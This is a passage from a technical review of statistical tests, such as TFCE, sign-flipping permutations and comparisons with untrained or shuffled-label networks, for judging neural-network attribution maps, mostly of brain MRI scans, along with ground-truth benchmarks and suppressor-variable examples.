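In a follow-up, *The utility of explainable AI for MRI analysis*, Hofmann, Goltermann and colleagues (2025) instead used brain atlases to divide the scans into regions, added up the relevance in each region, and correlated the total with an anatomical measurement of the same region. Most of these tests used a Bonferroni correction and none used TFCE.

Among 1,855 people, relevance for older age correlated with a thinner cortex in 42 of 68 cortical regions and a thicker cortex in one. The strongest correlation in the study, 0.69, was between the relevance and volume of the right lateral ventricle.

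This approach provides less detail but a clearer guarantee. With 68 tests, a Bonferroni correction requires a p-value below about 0.0007, which is easy to reach with nearly 2,000 people. The correction also gives strong control of the family-wise error rate, so each significant region counts as a separate finding. The test for each region doesn't use evidence from neighbouring regions, although the network's layers may spread relevance across the boundaries between them.

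The 2025 study also shows that the choice of baseline can change the conclusion. Perivascular spaces are small fluid-filled channels around blood vessels that become more common with age. In FLAIR maps, their relevance was significantly higher than the whole-brain average, but not significantly different from the average of voxels with positive relevance. An analyst could therefore report that these spaces were especially relevant to the network using the first baseline, but not using the second. Hofmann and colleagues took the cautious view that the networks did not use them consistently.

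They also acknowledge that untrained networks can produce misleading maps by responding to strong contrasts in an image, and they chose group statistics to average out this noise. Averaging removes errors that vary randomly from person to person, but not errors that everyone shares. In aligned scans, the edge of a ventricle is in nearly the same place in every brain. If that edge produces a false attribution of only 0.1 standard deviations, the expected t-value rises from 2.0 with 402 people to 10 with 10,000.

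### Other uses of TFCE on attribution maps

Published applications of TFCE to attribution maps appear to be few. Two others also use brain scans, and both compare two groups of people.

Suo, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic identification of Parkinsonism using clinical multi-contrast brain MRI*, trained a network to distinguish Parkinson's disease from related disorders called Parkinson-plus syndromes. For the 274 of 338 test patients that the network classified correctly, the team made occlusion maps, which record how the output changes when part of the scan is covered. They smoothed the maps and compared the two groups with a permutation test and TFCE. Parkinson's disease was associated with areas towards the back of the brain, and the other syndromes with structures along the midline.

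This comparison has two weaknesses. First, the team chose patients by whether the network was right, so the groups differ in the network's output as well as in their disease. Second, if each map explains the score for the patient's own diagnosis, the two sets of maps explain different outputs and could differ even where the patients' brains are the same. Explaining the same output for everyone, such as the score for Parkinson's disease minus the score for the other syndromes, would avoid the second weakness.

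*Decision processes in 3D structural MRI schizophrenia classification evaluated with saliency maps* uses TFCE with 20,000 iterations to compare Grad-CAM maps of patients with schizophrenia and healthy people. It then applies a further Bonferroni correction at a level of 0.0001 and keeps only the largest cluster. These steps make a chance finding less likely, but they don't prevent significance from leaking to neighbouring voxels. Keeping the largest cluster may even favour the areas with the most leaking. The study does allow for Grad-CAM's poor resolution by giving regions next to a significant voxel partial credit for it.

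Other studies run standard brain-imaging tests on saliency maps without mentioning TFCE. *Explainable 3D vision transformer framework for detecting brain anomalies* compares smoothed maps from four clinical groups of people with Parkinson's disease and corrects for family-wise error. *Mapping the association between tau-PET and Aβ-amyloid-PET using deep learning* looks for significant clusters in smoothed maps. It pools maps from the training, validation and test data, so some maps come from scans the network was trained on.

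### Comparing a trained network with untrained ones

These methods all treat the network as fixed and test whether its average attributions could have arisen by chance. None of them would show whether any network of the same design would produce the same pattern on the same images.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues tested whether saliency maps changed when they replaced a network's learned weights with random ones, or when they separately trained networks on randomly shuffled labels. For some methods the maps hardly changed, so they could not have shown much about what the network had learned.

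Later work has questioned how much these checks show. Yona and Greenfeld argued in 2021 that some of the results came from the tasks used. If the object is the only thing in a picture, for example, the maps of very different networks may all highlight it. Binder and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that randomising a network from the top down leaves the strong activations in its lower layers, so some similarity between the maps before and after is expected. They also showed that uninformative maps can pass easily. An attribution method may pass the check and still be wrong, or fail it and still highlight pixels the network uses.

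*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns the idea into a formal test. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it pictures of people, and found apparent activity because they had not corrected for multiple tests. The paper distinguishes results that disappear after such a correction from harder cases, where results are strong compared with chance but typical of a randomised network. TFCE with sign-flipping deals only with the first kind of result.

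The proposed test has four steps:

1. Choose a number that measures how well the explanation fits the network.
2. Calculate it for the trained network.
3. Calculate it again for *B* networks with the same design and random weights.
4. If *b* of the random networks score at least as high as the trained one, the p-value is (1 + *b*) ÷ (*B* + 1).

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 0.048. With 100, it is 0.0099.

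The paper's experiments use probes rather than attribution maps. Probes are simple classifiers trained on a network's internal activations. One set predicted whether film reviews were positive or negative from the layers of BERT, a language model. These probes did much better than guessing at every layer, but no layer's probe did significantly better than probes trained on the same layer of 100 randomly initialised copies of BERT. Much of the information was evidently available from the words themselves, without training the network.

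A second experiment predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of another language model, Pythia-160m. The random networks kept the trained model's embeddings, the input vectors that represent words or parts of words. Those embeddings already explained about 45% of the variation in location, which fell to about 38% by the last random layer. The trained network's final layers did significantly better than the random ones. The comparison therefore isolated what the later layers had added, which a comparison with guessing could not do.

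### Combining untrained networks with TFCE

We can't apply this idea with TFCE simply by subtracting an untrained network's map from the trained network's map for each input and then flipping the signs of the differences. That test would show only that the two networks are not identical. Two untrained networks with different random weights also produce different maps, and with enough inputs their difference will be significant too.

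The units of comparison have to be the networks. An analyst could average each of the *B* + 1 networks' signed maps over the same inputs, then standardise the averaged maps at each site by subtracting the mean of all *B* + 1 maps and dividing by their standard deviation. The analyst would then run TFCE on every standardised map and compare each site's score in the trained network's map with the largest score from each untrained network's map.

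Standardising matters because untrained networks respond more strongly to some places, such as sharp edges, than to others. After standardising, a trained network's attribution at an edge has to be unusual for an edge to count as significant. The procedure treats all the networks alike, so if training had changed nothing, the trained map would have at most a 5% chance of any false positive. As with ordinary TFCE, this is weak control. The combination follows from the logic of the two methods, but it would need testing on simulated data before use.

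A trained network may depend heavily on a region even when the test fails to reject this null hypothesis, because untrained networks may highlight the same region. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes a similar point about a third experiment, on parts of speech, where only BERT's middle layers were significantly better than random networks. The other layers still contained information about parts of speech, but much of it was already in the input.

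### Retraining on shuffled labels

Untrained networks differ from trained ones in many ways unrelated to the task, because training on any labels changes the size of the weights and the patterns the filters detect. A closer comparison is a network trained in the same way on the same images, but with the labels randomly shuffled.

Brain-imaging researchers already use this method with simpler classifiers. *Prioritizing spatial accuracy in high-resolution fMRI data using multivariate feature weight mapping* describes shuffling the order of the samples, recalculating the map of classifier weights for every shuffle, and recording the sizes of the resulting clusters. Each shuffle repeats the whole analysis, so the chance maps include any pattern that the classifier itself tends to create.

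Retraining deep networks for every shuffle takes a lot of computation. Hofmann and colleagues' main ensemble contains 30 networks, ten for each kind of scan. Twenty shuffles, the minimum for a p-value below 0.05, would require training 600 more networks, and the 5,000 permutations that are standard for TFCE would require training 150,000.

Differences in scale between maps can also mislead the test. A network trained on shuffled ages may learn nothing useful and predict the average age for nearly everyone, in which case its total relevance will be close to zero. Almost any network trained on the real ages would have larger attributions, so the test could again report the whole brain as significant. Dividing each map by its total absolute relevance prevents this, because the test then compares how the relevance is distributed.

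| Null hypothesis | What the analyst randomises | What a significant result supports | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The signed attribution averages zero | The signs of whole maps | This network's attributions consistently point one way | An untrained network can give the same result |
| Two groups of inputs have the same attributions | The group labels | This network's attributions differ between the groups | Differences between the images may be enough |
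| The map is typical of untrained networks | The weights | Training changed the attributions | Training on any labels might have done the same |
| The map is typical of networks trained on shuffled labels | The labels, before retraining | The real labels changed the attributions | Every shuffle requires a new network |

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists intermediate options, including partly trained networks and networks with only one random block of layers. These require less compute than retraining on shuffled labels and can show which stage of training, or which part of the network, a pattern depends on.

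### One trained network or many

In the Hofmann studies, people are the units of replication and the trained networks are fixed. A significant result therefore applies to those particular networks and to other people like those in the sample. This is the right design for checking a network that a hospital is about to use.

A significant result doesn't support a general claim such as "networks trained to predict age rely on the ventricles", because training the same design again with new random weights can produce a different network. In the 2021 study, the individual T1 networks had average errors between 4.0 and 5.5 years, and Hofmann and colleagues found that the networks' relevance maps varied too. Averaging the maps gives a more stable description of the ensemble, but it hides how much the maps differ between networks.

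A general claim needs several training runs, and the analyst must not count every map as independent. Suppose ten networks each produce maps for 400 inputs. At one site, the attributions vary between inputs with a standard deviation of 1, and the networks' own averages vary with a standard deviation of 0.3. Treating the 4,000 maps as independent gives a standard error of

√((1² + 0.3²) ÷ 4,000) = 0.017

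The correct standard error for the average over possible networks is at least

√(0.3² ÷ 10 + 1² ÷ 4,000) = 0.096

The t-value from the first calculation is nearly six times too high. Adding inputs barely reduces the uncertainty, because almost all of it comes from having only ten networks.

The remedy is to average each network's maps first and then flip the signs of those averages. With ten networks, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.001, and reaching 0.05 requires at least five. If all the networks learned from the same training data, the result still applies only to networks trained on that data.

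### A protocol

The following procedure uses TFCE where it works and adds the checks that sign-flipping leaves out. It assumes that the inputs are aligned, so that each position represents the same thing in every input.

1. **Write down the claim.** Decide whether it concerns one trained network or a way of training networks. Use inputs as the units for the first and training runs for the second.
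2. **Choose the inputs.** Use data that played no part in training, and keep only one of any set of near-copies. Don't select inputs by whether the network classified them correctly.
3. **Compute signed attributions for the same output every time.** If networks or groups differ in the overall size of their attributions and the claim concerns location, divide each map by its total absolute attribution.
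4. **Choose the comparison before looking at the results.** If the sign is likely to vary between inputs, compare groups or correlate the attributions with a measured variable. Never test absolute attributions against zero by flipping signs.
5. **Fix the TFCE settings.** These are the exponents, the definition of a neighbour, the lowest cut and any smoothing.
6. **Run at least 5,000 permutations with the maximum-statistic correction.** Flip the signs of whole maps for a test against zero or of paired differences, and shuffle the labels to compare groups.
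7. **Check the false positive rate.** Split the inputs from a single group at random into two halves, run the group comparison, and repeat this 200 times. Between about 2% and 8% of the runs should report something. For a test against zero, run the same code on simulated maps of symmetric noise. This check would have exposed the problem with absolute relevance immediately.
8. **Compare the result with untrained networks.** Use at least 20, and preferably 100 or more, with the networks as the units. If the claim is that the network learned a region's importance from the labels, retrain on shuffled labels as well, as far as the budget allows.
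9. **Report regions with a guarantee.** For each significant cluster, apply Localized Cluster Enhancement or calculate a lower bound on the true discovery proportion from the ordinary t-values. Neither result would mean that the network learned to use the region, which depends on step 8, or that the attribution method is correct.

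## Experiments in which the relevant pixels are known

An attribution can be reliable without being correct. If the attribution method makes an error at the same site in every input, like the false attribution at a ventricle's edge, that error becomes more statistically significant as the number of inputs grows.

Finding such errors requires cases where the right answer is known in advance. The simplest has only two inputs.

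### An input that helps without being informative

Let *y* be the class that a network has to predict, +1 or −1 equally often. Let *d* be a random disturbance with a mean of zero that is independent of *y*, such as uneven lighting. The inputs are

*x*₁ = *y* + *d* and *x*₂ = *d*

The network *x*₁ − *x*₂ predicts *y* perfectly because the disturbance cancels out, although *x*₂ alone is unrelated to *y*. Statisticians call an input like *x*₂, which improves predictions only by removing noise from another input, a suppressor variable. Stefan Haufe and colleagues used such examples in 2014 to show that even a linear model's weights can be misleading.

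Suppose an analyst has 100 inputs, *d* follows a standard normal distribution, and the analyst tests the attributions at *x*₂ by flipping signs. The verdict depends on the attribution:

| Attribution | Value at *x*₂ | Average | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | −1 for every input | −1 | Significant and negative |
| Absolute gradient | 1 for every input | 1 | Significant |
| Gradient times input | −*d* | 0 | Not significant, apart from the usual 5% of false positives |
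| Absolute gradient times input | The size of *d* | 0.80 | Significant, with a t-value of about 13 |

The network and the data are the same in all four rows.

Gradient times input averages zero at the uninformative input *x*₂, so the test correctly finds no effect there, but only by luck. The value at *x*₁ is *y* + *d*, which also averages zero, so the test misses the informative input too. Comparing the two classes solves this, because the average at *x*₁ is +1 in one class and −1 in the other, while the average at *x*₂ is zero in both. In a linear network, though, each attribution is the input multiplied by a constant, so the analyst would get the same result from the raw inputs without a network.

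The result also depends on the zero point of the input scale. If *d* averaged 5, as a brightness value might, the network would work equally well, but gradient times input would average −5 at *x*₂ and be highly significant.

### Used by the network, or informative about the target?

Whether *x*₂ counts as a false positive depends on what we claim the map shows. If we set *x*₂ to zero, the output becomes *y* + *d*, which has the wrong sign for 16% of inputs, so in that sense the network clearly uses *x*₂. A map that highlights *x*₂ would therefore pass common tests of "faithfulness", which delete an input and measure how much accuracy falls.

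Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, argue for a stricter standard, the statistical association property. An attribution method has this property if every input it marks as important is statistically associated with the target. They argue that people use attribution maps to discover causes of disease, detect shortcuts and choose what to change, all of which assume this association. In one of their examples, a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age. Because normal blood pressure rises with age, a good network may use age to adjust the reading. A doctor who sees age highlighted could wrongly conclude that age predicts the disease.

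The word "uses" is also ambiguous. If the real lighting changes, *x*₁ and *x*₂ change together and the output stays the same, but if someone edits only *x*₂, the output changes.

"Used" seems the better standard for claims about the network, since an engineer needs to know that predictions will fail if the sensor that supplies *x*₂ breaks. Claims about a disease, or anything else outside the network, require the input to be informative. Sign-flipping shows only that an average differs from zero, and the attribution method determines what that average means, so the test alone doesn't establish that an input is used or informative.

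Requiring each input to be associated with the target by itself can also be too strict. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, give an example with two independent signals, *s*₁ and *s*₂, where the target is the sign of their product. The inputs are *s*₁ + *d*, *s*₂ − *d* and *d*. The third is a suppressor, but none of the three is associated with the target by itself, because the sign of one signal reveals nothing without the other. Applied to one input at a time, the rule would leave nothing to highlight. (Tests of conditional independence, which ask what an input adds to the others, go the other way and count a suppressor as relevant.)

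This example also shows that the gradient's behaviour in the first example doesn't generalise. The derivatives of the product *s*₁ × *s*₂ with respect to the three inputs are *s*₂, *s*₁ and *s*₁ − *s*₂. If both signals are standard normal, all three derivatives average zero, so a test of signed gradients finds nothing. The absolute gradients average 0.80, 0.80 and 1.13, so the suppressor ranks first.

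### Methods that give suppressors no credit

*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) calculates what many attribution methods do with a two-input problem like the first one. Gradients, integrated gradients, LIME and SHAP all gave the suppressor some importance, as did two procedures that remove or shuffle inputs and measure how much worse the model performs. Keeping only the highest-ranked inputs doesn't solve this, because the suppressor's weight can be larger than the informative input's. In the paper's model, if the noise in the two inputs has a correlation of 0.8 and is three times as strong in *x*₁ as in the suppressor, the suppressor's weight is 2.4 times as large.

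A few methods gave the suppressor exactly zero, and all of them use the correlations in the data as well as the network. The simplest, Pattern, replaces each weight with the covariance between that input and the network's output, which in the first example is 1 for *x*₁ and 0 for *x*₂. However, Pattern shows which inputs carry the information in the output, whether or not the network uses them. If we added a third input that was a copy of *y* and the network gave it zero weight, its covariance with the output would still be 1.

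Gjølbye and colleagues extended Pattern to non-linear networks. Their method, PatternLocal, approximates the network with a linear model around one input, then measures how nearby training examples vary with that model's output. In the example with two signals, PatternLocal assigns zero to the suppressor. After extensive tuning, it did better than the alternatives on two image benchmarks. However, the tuning used validation images from the same benchmarks, where the relevant pixels are known, and an analyst with real data wouldn't have that information.

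### Artificial lesions and hidden shapes

Budding, Eitel and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating saliency methods on artificial data with different background types*, trained networks to detect artificial lesions. One class of images had no lesions, and the other had two faint circular lesions, each 10 pixels across, in the upper half of a 140 by 192 pixel image. The background was either smooth computer-generated noise or a slice of a real brain scan. The networks classified 98.3% of the noise images and 94.2% of the brain images correctly.

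The team then scored several saliency methods on 200 images with lesions. The plain gradient did relatively well on both backgrounds. A basic form of LRP did well on brain slices but less well on noise, and PatternNet, a deep-network version of Pattern, did the reverse. Guided backpropagation, DeConvNet and PatternNet often reproduced the background instead of isolating the lesions.

Two details make the scores less reassuring. The lesions cover only about 160 of 26,880 pixels, so a map that wrongly highlights just 1% of the background marks more background pixels than there are lesion pixels. The scores also leave out images without lesions, where the gradient and basic LRP, two of the better methods, sometimes showed lesions that did not exist.

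Other benchmarks added suppressors deliberately. Many popular methods performed poorly on the linear problem in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021). In *XAI-TRIS*, Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023) added three non-linear problems and found that popular methods often failed to do significantly better than random maps or simple edge detectors.

The XAI-TRIS images contain small Tetris-like shapes on a noisy background. In one version the noise is spatially smooth, which turns some background pixels into suppressors. A pixel just outside a shape has nearly the same noise as a pixel just inside, so a network can subtract one from the other.

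This arrangement is difficult for TFCE because the suppressors lie next to the signal. In a map of absolute gradients, the shape and its surroundings could form one cluster and raise each other's scores. A signed map would separate them wherever their weights had opposite signs, since TFCE scores positive and negative regions separately.

### Forty-five thousand brain scans

The largest test, by Siegel, Cole and colleagues (2025) in *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging*, used about 45,000 scans from UK Biobank, a British health study. They left the scans unaltered and changed what the networks had to predict.

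The team started with ordinary measurements, such as the volume of the hippocampus. A network could predict this volume from other parts of the brain, because brain regions tend to shrink together with age. They therefore used regression to remove the variation that each measurement shared with other regions, leaving a target that depended almost entirely on one region. As a check, they blanked out that region and trained new networks on the rest of the brain. These networks explained at most 4% of the variation in nine of the ten targets, but 31% in the tenth, the brain stem.

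For each attribution method, the team then measured how often the correct region was among the three highest-ranked and how often the map had a false alarm, meaning strong relevance more than 2 cm outside the region. SmoothGrad is the gradient averaged over many slightly noisy copies of the input. The LRP column shows one of the four sets of rules they tried.

| Target | Grad-CAM: region found | SmoothGrad: region found | LRP: false alarm | SmoothGrad: false alarm |
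|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pallidum, intensity | 71% | 99% | 28% | 1% |
| Putamen, intensity | 0% | 99% | 48% | 1% |
| Caudate, volume | 84% | 100% | 53% | 0% |
| Hippocampus, volume | 6% | 99% | 68% | 0% |
| Short insular gyrus, thickness | 0% | 99% | 98% | 4% |
| Postcentral gyrus, thickness | 14% | 100% | 83% | 22% |
| Orbital gyrus, area | 68% | 99% | 32% | 5% |
| Gyrus rectus, area | 61% | 99% | 22% | 2% |

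Using earlier layers with finer grids did not reliably improve Grad-CAM. The other LRP rules had false alarm rates between 8% and 99%. LRP's basic rule, which is equivalent to gradient times input, performed well, so the problem seems to lie in the more elaborate rules developed for photographs. The ranking reversed on photographs, where LRP and Grad-CAM did well and SmoothGrad did worse. But the methods were scored there only against the outline of the labelled object, which may not be what the network used.

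The blanking experiment shows that the rest of the brain can't predict the target on its own, but the same is true of *x*₂ in the first example, so some of LRP's false alarms could be suppressors that the network really used. Siegel and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and argue that a medical map should not emphasise suppressors anyway. SmoothGrad's maps make it less likely that suppressors explain most of the false alarms, since gradients also give suppressors credit but showed little outside the target regions. However, the team kept only the top 1% of each map, so a weak, widespread effect could have been missed.

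These results matter for the published uses of TFCE because Hofmann and colleagues' study of age used LRP and the schizophrenia study used Grad-CAM. Their networks differed from the ones in these experiments, so their maps are not necessarily wrong, but no permutation test would have removed this kind of error. In Siegel and colleagues' study, LRP's false patterns appeared in the average maps as well as in individual ones, and a test across people is designed to detect such consistent patterns.

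### Opposite results, both significant

In the same study, Siegel and colleagues trained a network to estimate age from brain scans, then compared its attribution maps for 142 people with multiple sclerosis and matched healthy people. They tested every voxel using 200 permutations, controlled the family-wise error rate at 5%, and adjusted for age and sex.

LRP, Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation assigned significantly more relevance to the areas around the ventricles in patients, while SmoothGrad, gradient times input and DeepLift (which compares the network's response with its response to a reference image) assigned significantly less. The methods disagreed in the same way on a second network trained from a different random start.

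Siegel and colleagues conclude that the two explanations can't both be true. This is not quite certain, because the methods measure different quantities. Saturation, for example, could make the gradient small for very large ventricles even if they contribute a lot. But DeepLift doesn't rely only on the local gradient, and its results agreed with those of the gradient methods. Together with LRP's false alarms in the tests with known answers, this makes LRP the more likely source of the error. The permutation test doesn't help us choose between the two results, since both passed it.

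### Maps of brain activity

Researchers have also compared attribution maps with conventional maps of brain activity. In *Comparing interpretation methods in mental state decoding analyses with deep learning models*, Thomas, Ré and Poldrack (2022) trained networks to use functional MRI to recognise what people were doing or feeling. Their three datasets covered movement (44 people), working memory (44 people), and pain and social rejection (58 people).

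Thomas and colleagues judged the maps by their similarity to a standard analysis, which tests each voxel separately for a difference in activity, and by their faithfulness, meaning whether the network lost accuracy without the highlighted voxels. Maps from gradient-based methods were more similar to the standard analysis, while those from LRP and methods that use a reference input were more faithful. The researchers therefore recommend gradient-based methods for studying the brain and the others for studying the network.

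This result partly conflicts with the 45,000-scan study, where LRP did badly, but the two studies used different criteria. A voxel can be necessary to the network even if it doesn't differ between mental states by itself, as with a suppressor. The standard analysis can also identify active regions that the network doesn't use because another region carries the same information.

*Improving the Interpretability of fMRI Decoding Using Deep Neural Networks* (McClure, Moraczewski and colleagues, 2023) avoided this difficulty by using artificial brain images from three classes. Each class had one active region of its own, two that it shared with one other class, and three that were active in every class. The correct map for a class was its pattern minus the average of all three patterns. If active regions have a value of 1 in the patterns, the correct map has a value of 2/3 in the region unique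 to the class, 1/3 in regions shared with one other class, and 0 in regions active in every class.

Attribution maps differed widely in quality even when the networks predicted about equally well, so high accuracy is not evidence that a map is good. The maps improved when the team trained the networks on inputs with small, deliberately misleading changes. Some linear models produced good maps on the artificial images, but deep networks produced better ones on real scans.

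### Watermarks and exact explanations

Two studies from 2026 separate the attribution method's errors from the network's. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) used 4,800 pictures of cats and 4,800 of dogs, some with a translucent watermark in a fixed position. The watermark was on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats in one training set, which made it a useful clue, on half of each in a second set, and absent from a third. They trained 25 networks on each set.

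The first group of networks learned to use the watermark. Their chance of scoring a random dog picture above a random cat picture was 92% when the watermark helped distinguish the classes, but fell to 79% when it was equally common in both.

The attribution maps hardly reflected this difference. The team tested five methods, including integrated gradients and two forms of LRP, and measured the average absolute importance in the watermarked area relative to the whole image. Whether the test picture had a watermark explained more than 45% of the variation in this measure, while whether the watermark had been a clue in training explained at most 3%. The maps highlighted the watermark even for networks trained without any watermarks, and they resembled the output of a simple edge detector.

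If an analyst ran TFCE on such maps, comparing each pixel with the picture's average, the watermark would probably be significant for all three groups. The comparison with untrained networks would help, because a sharp edge should stand out in their maps too.

The study may exaggerate the failure for two reasons. First, networks trained without watermarks scored 90%, but this fell to 87% when half the test pictures had watermarks. The watermark therefore did affect their answers, and some of the attribution may have been faithful. Second, the team discarded the signs of the attributions. A watermark that works as a clue should consistently push the output towards "dog", while an irrelevant one might push it either way, so signed maps might have made it possible to distinguish the networks.

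Lobet and Chiaromonte (2026), in *Aligned explanations in neural networks*, built networks that need no separate attribution method. For each picture, the network computes a coefficient for every pixel, multiplies it by the pixel's value and adds up the products to get its answer, so the coefficients describe the last step exactly.

On artificial pictures of shapes, one version was highly accurate, but its coefficients located the relevant shapes hardly better than chance. Its early layers had already computed the answer, and the coefficients only passed it on. Versions with a better-designed final stage located the shapes well, and before tuning they did better than Grad-CAM. A map can therefore add up exactly to the network's output and still fail to locate what the network recognised.

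### Has anyone tested clusters against a known answer?

None of these studies appears to have applied TFCE, or any other cluster test, to attribution maps for which the relevant pixels are known. The closest is the voxel-wise comparison of people with multiple sclerosis, but the relevant voxels there are unknown. The share of false sites in a significant TFCE region of an attribution map has therefore not yet been measured.

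The brain measurements, the watermark and the XAI-TRIS problems with fixed shapes could supply that measurement, because their relevant regions stay in the same place. The artificial lesions are unsuitable because they move from image to image, which would make the t-values at any one pixel low.

The brain measurements look the most promising. An analyst could take the maps for the hippocampus, subtract each person's average relevance across the brain, run TFCE, and record how far each significant voxel lies from the hippocampus. Errors from cluster leaking should lie at or near the edge of the true region, while errors from the attribution method can appear anywhere. Running the same test with SmoothGrad and LRP would help show how many of the false discoveries come from TFCE and how many from the saliency maps.

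## Where neighbouring sites share signal in a network, and where they do not

TFCE helps only if true signal occupies neighbouring sites more than noise does. Brain tissue meets this condition reasonably well. Whether a network's maps meet it depends on the inputs, the attribution method and the layer, and in some layers "neighbouring" has no meaning. When the condition fails, sign-flipping usually still keeps the error rate at 5%, because the flipped maps have the same layout as the real one, but the test becomes less sensitive or produces a significant region that is misleading.

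### Inputs that line up

According to the review *Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging* (2022), registration to a standard brain allows researchers to average attribution maps across people. It helps that all brains have the same parts in the same arrangement.

Eitel, Albrecht and colleagues (2021), in *Patch individual filter layers in CNNs*, designed a network that uses this alignment. An ordinary convolutional layer applies the same filters everywhere, because a cat's ears could be anywhere in a photograph. They replaced the last convolutional layer with one that learns separate filters for each patch of the brain. Their network trained faster and predicted about as well as the original, which suggests that position is informative in aligned scans.

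In unaligned photographs, the same pixel may show a dog's ear in one picture and sky in the next. A pixel-wise test then finds either nothing or the places where photographers tend to put objects. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compared attribution methods on 1,000 photographs in which a randomly chosen point would fall inside the box around the object 61% of the time. A test across such pictures would probably report a large region in the middle that reflects how people compose photographs, and TFCE would strengthen it.

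Some photographs, such as those of faces, can be aligned. *Canonical Saliency Maps* (2021) compared three ways of combining their saliency maps: no alignment, alignment by a few key points, and mapping every face onto one standard face. Mapping onto the standard face gave the best results in all cases. Better alignment should also raise t-values. In *Cortical surface registration using unsupervised learning* (2020), flexible warping of maps of the brain's folds gave sharper group averages and smaller standard deviations than rigid alignment. But warping also adds uncertainty, so *Visual Feature Attribution using Wasserstein GANs* (2017) developed disease maps that do not need it.

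Most objects have no standard template. *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (2020) averaged saliency maps within each object category. Some averages were informative. In the one for sinks, the area above the sink stood out because the detector had learned to use the tap. But the average for giraffes showed bodies facing both left and right, so a test on those maps would combine the heads of some giraffes with the hindquarters of others.

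One remedy is to sort the maps into groups, such as left-facing and right-facing giraffes, and test each group separately. The analyst should sort by something other than the attributions, such as a label for the animal's pose. Sorting by the attributions would be circular, because a group of maps chosen for high values in one corner will have high values there even if all the maps are noise. Splitting the data in half doesn't help if the second half is again sorted by its attributions.

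Larger sites also tolerate small shifts. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) divides each image into a fixed grid of blocks, averages the attribution within each block, and ranks the blocks from lowest to highest. An object that moves by less than a block mostly stays in the same block. With a 7 by 7 grid, the average rank is 25, so subtracting 25 gives even absolute attributions a meaningful zero. If every ordering of the blocks were equally likely, the centred ranks would be symmetric around zero, as sign-flipping requires. The study itself keeps a separate ranking for each image, because averaging across images would hide the differences between them.

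An analyst can avoid the alignment problem by studying one picture. *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (2025) examines averages of LRP maps over many altered copies of a picture, made by changing its colours or adding noise. The objects stay in place, so the sites match across copies. A significant result would apply only to that picture, and with enough copies almost any pixel with a nonzero average would be significant.

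### Gaps and grids in gradient maps

Even when inputs are aligned, gradient maps can break a real region into pieces. Many networks shrink their feature maps by moving a filter two pixels at a time (a stride of 2), so different pixels are multiplied by different filter weights. *Fixed smooth convolutional layer for avoiding checkerboard artifacts in CNNs* (2020) explains that this leaves a checkerboard pattern in the gradients of ordinary image classifiers.

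In a small example from *Smooth Deep Saliency* (Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues, 2024), a 2 by 2 filter with weights of 1, 1, 1 and −1 moves across a 16 by 16 image with a stride of 2, so it applies exactly one weight to each pixel. If the output is the sum of the filter's results, the gradient is 1 at 192 pixels and −1 at the other 64, in a regular pattern.

Suppose a statistic map had this pattern, with t-values of 2.5 and −2.5. The 192 positive pixels all connect into one cluster, so with *E* = 0.5 each scores √192 × 2.5³ ÷ 3 = 72.2. No two negative pixels touch, even at a corner, so each has a score with a magnitude of 5.2. The positive scores are 14 times as large only because of the layout of the filter's weights.

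Gaps can be more severe when a layer skips input sites. *Model Stitching and Visualization How GAN Generators can Invert Networks in Real-Time* (2023) describes 1 by 1 filters with a stride of 2, which occur in the common classifiers ResNet34 and ResNet50. Such a layer passes gradient to only a quarter of its input sites, on a fixed grid. Parallel layers can still pass gradient to the other sites, so the final map may have an uneven pattern instead of complete gaps. In a flat region of 16 sites at a height of 2.5, each site scores 20.8 if the sites are connected, but only 5.2 if gaps isolate them from one another.

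The effect on significance depends on the noise. If every site in the real and flipped maps is isolated, a site's score depends only on its own height, and TFCE gives the same p-values as the ordinary maximum-statistic test. If the signal is fragmented while the noise elsewhere is smooth, TFCE does worse than the ordinary test, because large chance clusters raise the significance threshold for every site.

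*Saliency strikes back* (Muzellec, Fel and colleagues, 2023) traced much of the fine-grained noise in gradients to striding and to max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small block. In ResNet50, the noise jumped at every max-pooling step. An untrained ResNet50 showed a similar trend, so the noise comes largely from the network's design rather than its training. Replacing max-pooling with average-pooling reduced the noise.

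Muzellec and colleagues then removed the finest detail from the gradients. The filtered gradients predicted the effect of small changes to the input nearly as well as the originals, and the resulting maps scored better on tests of faithfulness. This supports smoothing gradient maps before TFCE. They used training images to choose the amount of filtering for each network and attribution method. An analyst should also choose it on images that are not used in the significance test.

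Herdt and colleagues removed the grid at its source. One of their methods averages four shifted versions of the gradient. In the 16 by 16 example, every pixel would then receive the average of the four weights, 0.5, and the pattern would disappear. Another replaces the striding layers with smoother ones trained to give the same output. The replacement lowered ResNet50's accuracy only from 76.15% to 76.05%.

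The smoother layers had mixed effects on faithfulness, however. They made the maps about 2% better on a test that adds the highest-ranked pixels to a blurred picture, but about 12% worse on a test that deletes them. Herdt and colleagues suggest that the original network may rely on some pixels more than on their neighbours because of its strides. If so, part of the grid would accurately reflect the network, and smoothing would hide it.

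Saliency maps also contain noise unrelated to grids. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019), in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, replaced the top left corner of every training picture with a 10 by 10 patch of random pixels, about a tenth of the picture. The patch could not help the network, but the gradient there was still nonzero across the test data. They argue that networks pass irrelevant features forward instead of filtering them out. This kind of noise can fill a compact area, and TFCE would then strengthen it. If the gradient's sign varied from picture to picture, the patch would not be significant in a test of signed gradients, but it would be in a test of absolute gradients against zero.

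### Smoothness that comes from enlargement

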